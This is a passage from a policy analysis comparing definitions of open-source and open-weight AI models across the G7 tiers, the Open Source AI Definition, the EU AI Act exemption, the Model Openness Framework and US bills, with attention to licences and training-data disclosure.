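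On a strict reading, OLMo could miss the top tier too, because the training data must be under an open source licence. An institute that collects web pages can license its own selection but not the copyright in every page. The G7 probably meant that developers should license what they own and make the rest available, since no model trained on ordinary web text would qualify if every page needed an open licence.

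The G7 defines an open source licence as one that permits use, inspection, modification and redistribution "without restrictions". Its glossary refers readers to two lists of recognised licences. Both include the MIT licence, although a literal reading of "without restrictions" would exclude even that. The G7's test is therefore much closer to the advice on Data.gov than to OMB's strict reading of the Act. Unlike the Act, the G7 definition also protects "use".

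A few releases don't fit any tier well. Kimi K2's licence, which includes a duty to display the model's name, isn't a recognised open source licence, but it doesn't clearly restrict how people use the model. The Open Source Initiative (2026), which helped draft the Vision, says the lowest tier covers models with "proprietary licensing", so K2 presumably belongs there. Weights released without any deployment code don't fit any tier, although the Vision's principles place models that "share only weights" at the bottom of the spectrum.

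RedMonk sorted 68 well-known models by their licences and found 28 closed models, 20 in the Open Weights tier and 20 in the Weights Available tier. None reached the upper two tiers, and RedMonk left out OLMo and Pythia because they don't compete with the leading models. IBM came close, since it publishes detailed training methods but not the training code. It fell short despite its record score on the transparency index, which shows how little the tiers depend on documentation.

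### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that approves licences for open source software, published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. People must be free to use, study, modify and share an AI system for any purpose. To make those freedoms practical, they must also get the system in the form best suited to modifying it. For an ordinary program, that form is the source code. For a machine-learning system, it has three parts:

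- information about the training data, detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system
- the complete code for training and running the system
- the parameters, such as the weights

For example, the river agency could publish its two numbers under MIT-0, and anyone could then forecast with them or change them. But the numbers would not yet count as "Open Source weights", because the definition applies the same requirements to weights on their own. The agency would also have to publish the program that fitted them and explain where it measured the rain, how it chose the ten years and which readings it left out. It could keep the readings private.

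Under the G7's Open Source AI tier, the agency would also have to publish the readings, unless that was legally or technically impossible. The Open Source Initiative points out this difference, and also that the G7 is less strict in another way: it asks for information about the data only when the data are missing, whereas the Open Source AI Definition always requires it. A developer who releases all the data therefore has slightly less to document under the G7 tier, although few people could make sense of trillions of words of raw text without a description.

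The Open Source Initiative does not specify how weights become legally free. It says they may be free "by their nature" or may need a licence. This allows for the uncertainty about whether copyright applies to weights, but it offers less protection than the legal guarantee that the OPEN Government Data Act requires.

### The EU's exemption for open-source models

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to document them for the regulator and for businesses that build on them. Article 53(2) exempts open-source models from this duty. To qualify, according to the text quoted in Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024), a model's licence must allow "access, usage, modification, and distribution", and its developer must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and how to use it.

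Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you* stresses that the exemption covers only some of the rules. A company with an exempt model must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The EU therefore requires every provider to disclose some information about training data, but this requirement is separate from its definition of open source.

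The European Commission (2025) explained the exemption in guidelines published in July. According to LexBlog, users must be able to obtain the model without payment, use it for any purpose, and adapt and redistribute it without restriction. Digital4Planet adds that a licence that allows only non-commercial use does not qualify. DeepSeek's V4 meets these licence conditions, while Kimi K3, Ergo and Llama 3.1 don't.

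The guidelines allow more restrictions on access than OMB does. A developer may take reasonable safety and security measures, such as verifying users, so Meta's sign-up form might be acceptable in the EU if it served safety, though Llama's licence is not.

The exemption also depends on something no open-format rule considers, which is how powerful the model is. Models with "systemic risk" can't have it, whatever their licence. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 calculations. A common estimate of the number is:

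6 × weights used per token × training tokens

A model that uses 100 billion weights per token and trains on 32 trillion tokens needs about 1.9 × 10^25 calculations, so the largest open-weight models can easily exceed the threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that developers of models above it must notify the Commission and take steps to make those models safe and secure. A CSV file, by contrast, is in an open format even if its data is dangerous.

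Many government models need no exemption because they are not general-purpose models. In the European Commission's summary of the guidelines, a general-purpose model is one that took more than 10^23 calculations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that forecasts river levels, for example, does not generate any of these.

### The Model Openness Framework

White, Osborne and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Openness Framework*, keep two questions apart that the G7 combines. "Openness" concerns the licence on each component, and "completeness" concerns how many components the developer released. The framework, which comes from a Linux Foundation project, lists 17 components and sorts models into three classes:

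- Class III, Open Model, requires the architecture, the final weights, a technical report, test results, a model card and a data card, which describes the training data.
- Class II, Open Tooling, adds the code for training, running and testing the model, and any data used in the tests.
- Class I, Open Science, adds a research paper, the training data, the code that prepared the data, and checkpoints from during training.

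Almost every required component needs an open licence of a suitable type. White and colleagues classify weights as data and recommend a data licence for them, though they also accept software licences such as MIT. They worry that most software licences don't mention data, so a developer might later try to charge people who had already built products on the weights. They call this an untested legal grey area. Training data are the main exception. A Class I developer can release them under any licence or none, because most of the text belongs to other people.

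A model that does well under the G7's tiers can do badly here. V4 qualifies as Open Weights AI, but it probably misses even Class III because DeepSeek names no data sets and doesn't seem to provide a data card. Kimi K3 can't qualify for any class, because one restrictive licence on an essential component disqualifies the whole release.

Developers classify their own models, and others can dispute the classification. Each release should include a small JSON file that lists every component, its location and its licence. An agency could copy much of that into its data inventory, which would be easier than extracting the same facts from a model card.

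### Comparison with the open-format criteria

| Criterion | G7, Open Weights AI | Open Source AI Definition | EU exemption | Model Openness Framework, Class III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine readable | No rule | No rule | No rule | Weights in a format that common AI software can use |
| Platform independent | Deployment code instead | Code for running the system instead | Information on architecture and use instead | The architecture as code |
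| Free format, open standard | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| Open terms on the contents | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Documentation | Not required | Information about the training data | Architecture and use | Model card, data card, report and test results |
| Training code | Not required | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Training data | Not required | A description | A summary, under a separate duty | A description |

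All four definitions keep the requirement of free reuse almost unchanged. They exclude licences that ban commercial use, as the 2009 directive would, and the MIT licence can satisfy them all. On reuse, they are closer to the 2009 wording than to the 2025 definition of an open format.

The missing rules on file formats matter less when a developer publishes its deployment code. Even if the developer stores the weights in its own format, that code has to read the files, so any programmer can learn the layout from it as they would from a written specification, though code is harder to follow.

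Requiring deployment code is a weaker substitute for requiring platform independence. A model that runs only on NVIDIA chips can be Open Weights AI, because the G7 doesn't require code that works on other makers' hardware. But the deployment code requirement rules out weights that nobody outside the company can run, even though the open-format test allows them. An agency that wants people to be able to use its model would do best to meet both tests.

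The G7's definition of deployment code also includes code that makes a model compatible with standard software. That suits Llama-style models, which need little code of their own. The glossary lists the tokenizer under training code, although people also need it to run a model.

The open-format definitions have no equivalent to the requirements for training code and data. The closest is the "Complete" principle in OMB's 2013 policy, but it applied to the data an agency published, not to the material used to produce that data.

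### US bills and state laws

As of early December 2026, no US federal law appears to define an open-weight model, although several proposals depend on some idea of openness.

The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in March 2026, would make large developers publish information about their training data, tests and computing. It exempts "a fully open-source model" but does not include that term among the eleven it defines. If a court accepted the looser everyday meaning, DeepSeek could put the MIT licence on its weights and avoid describing its training data. Under the Open Source Initiative's definition, only developers who already describe their data would be exempt, which makes much more sense for a transparency law.

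The House also has a discussion draft from June, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Its opening definitions describe an AI model as the set of weights that define a mathematical function, which supports treating weights as data. They define "model weight" but not an open-weight model. The draft gives releasing a weight as an example of a change that could require a new assessment of catastrophic risk.

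The Open-Source AI Leadership Act (H.R. 10152) was introduced on 27 August 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th)* (2026), and a House subcommittee passed it five days later. In *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), the sponsor's office says "qualified open models" are those that US persons develop and make available, excluding any from covered nations or entities they control. As described, the definition depends on who made the model. Presumably, Ergo could therefore qualify despite Amazon's restrictions, while DeepSeek's V4 could not, even though it has an MIT licence.

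California comes closest to a definition in state law. AB 853, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, regulates websites that host generative AI. *SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now* quotes the law's definition of a hosting platform as one that "makes available for download the source code or model weights" of such a system, whether or not the platform charges. A platform must not knowingly offer a system that omits the required disclosures from its output. The licence is irrelevant, so the law would treat V4, K3 and a model that people pay to download the same way.

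The clearest definitions are in a draft statute, without legal force, by the policy writer Dean W. Ball. It defines an "open-weights release" as one that makes the model's parameters available for download. An "open-source release" also includes the code and training data, under a commonly recognised open source licence.

### Spectrum or threshold

The G7 states that openness "is not binary". RedMonk agrees, because a developer can release or withhold each part of a model separately, whereas a program is either open source or not. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) replaces the term "open source AI" with "open spectrum AI". Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* places open-weight models between closed and open-source models. A yes-or-no label would group companies that publish only weights either with OLMo's developers, who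 publish their data, or with developers who publish nothing.

The argument for a threshold is that users need to know whether they are allowed to use a model. A hospital can't use a model whose licence forbids medical use, however many of its components are released. White and colleagues treat a licence as either open or not, as the open source software movement does. They classify GPT-J, an older model from EleutherAI, as open because it has the Apache 2.0 licence, but they exclude BLOOM because its licence restricts use. An earlier scale based on degrees of openness had counted both as open.

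BLOOM also shows a weakness in the G7's ranking, which puts licence terms and the release of training materials on one scale. BLOOM comes with its data and code, but its use restrictions put it in the lowest tier. OpenAI's gpt-oss comes without training data but ranks higher because its licence is Apache 2.0. A company that wants to avoid legal trouble would agree with that order, but a researcher who wants to know how training data affect a model would rank BLOOM higher.

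White and colleagues have the better structure, since they set a threshold for permission and then grade what the developer released. The drawback is that a restricted model such as BLOOM gets no grade, though a user might still want to know how complete it is. Lawmakers need thresholds anyway, because a company either has the EU exemption or doesn't. Even the G7's spectrum consists of four categories, each with its own requirements.

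### Whether developers must share training data

The strongest supporters of sharing regard training data as the source code of a model. Sam Johnston of the Open Source Alliance says in *Open Weight Definition Adds Balance To Open Source AI Integrity* (Bridgwater, 2025) that "for AI, the data is the source". Without the data, nobody can independently repeat the training, or remove something the model should not have learned and retrain it. RedMonk considers this a legitimate objection to weaker definitions.

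It also considers the practical objections legitimate. Large data sets have extremely complicated licences and can take months to download. At roughly four bytes per token, 32 trillion tokens take up 128 terabytes, which would take about four months to download at 100 megabits per second. Privacy is another obstacle, because a hospital may be able to release a model trained on patients' scans but not the scans themselves. A strict rule would make its model ineligible whatever else the hospital published. Amanda Brock of OpenUK, an industry body, told Bridgwater that legal barriers to opening data should be irrelevant to the definition of openness.

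The G7's exception for impossible cases is a reasonable compromise, but much depends on who judges what is impossible. A four-month download is inconvenient but possible. A company that fears a lawsuit might call sharing legally impossible when it is only risky, and the Vision appoints nobody to check. In the glossary, information about unshared data "must should include" a complete description, a drafting error that leaves it unclear whether the description is compulsory.

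The Open Source Initiative's rule requires a description of the training data in every case, which avoids arguments about whether sharing the data is impossible. But it also lets a company withhold data that it could easily share. The G7's rule is better for a public agency, because the agency's training data are often public records that it should publish anyway.

### Whether "open weights" should be a recognised label

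Supporters of the label want an accurate name for models such as gpt-oss and V4, whose developers give broad permission but do not release the training data. In January 2025 the Open Source Alliance published a draft Open Weight Definition. Bridgwater reports that anyone could use and share a qualifying model for free, in any field, but might not be able to study or modify it fully. RedMonk similarly likes the G7's label because it would give companies a term with some of the appeal of "open" while preserving the meaning of "open source".

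The objection is that companies would get that appeal while giving too little in return. Users of an open-weight model can train it further, but Bridgwater concedes that they can't fully remove data it has learned from or properly deal with biases in those data. A recognised label might also reduce the pressure on developers to publish more. RedMonk doubts that the G7 can make the industry adopt its terms, and asks whether governments should be defining them at all.

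People already use "open-weight" for different things. In a statement that more than 200 organizations signed, Microsoft describes open-weight models as ones that anyone can download, inspect, modify and run on their own infrastructure. It doesn't mention an open source licence or a right to redistribute. The Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI* calls Kimi K3 the world's leading open-weight model, and Amazon uses the term for Ergo. Under the G7's definitions, Kimi K3 and Ergo are both only Weights Available AI.

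The difference would matter if a law rewarded developers for open weights. In October 2026, the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposed letting AI companies cooperate on security without antitrust liability if they regularly released capable open-weight models. The plan relies on many hosts competing to offer each model, which pushes prices towards the cost of computing. If Congress used the everyday meaning of "open-weight", a company could claim the protection with a licence like K3's and still decide which large hosts could compete.
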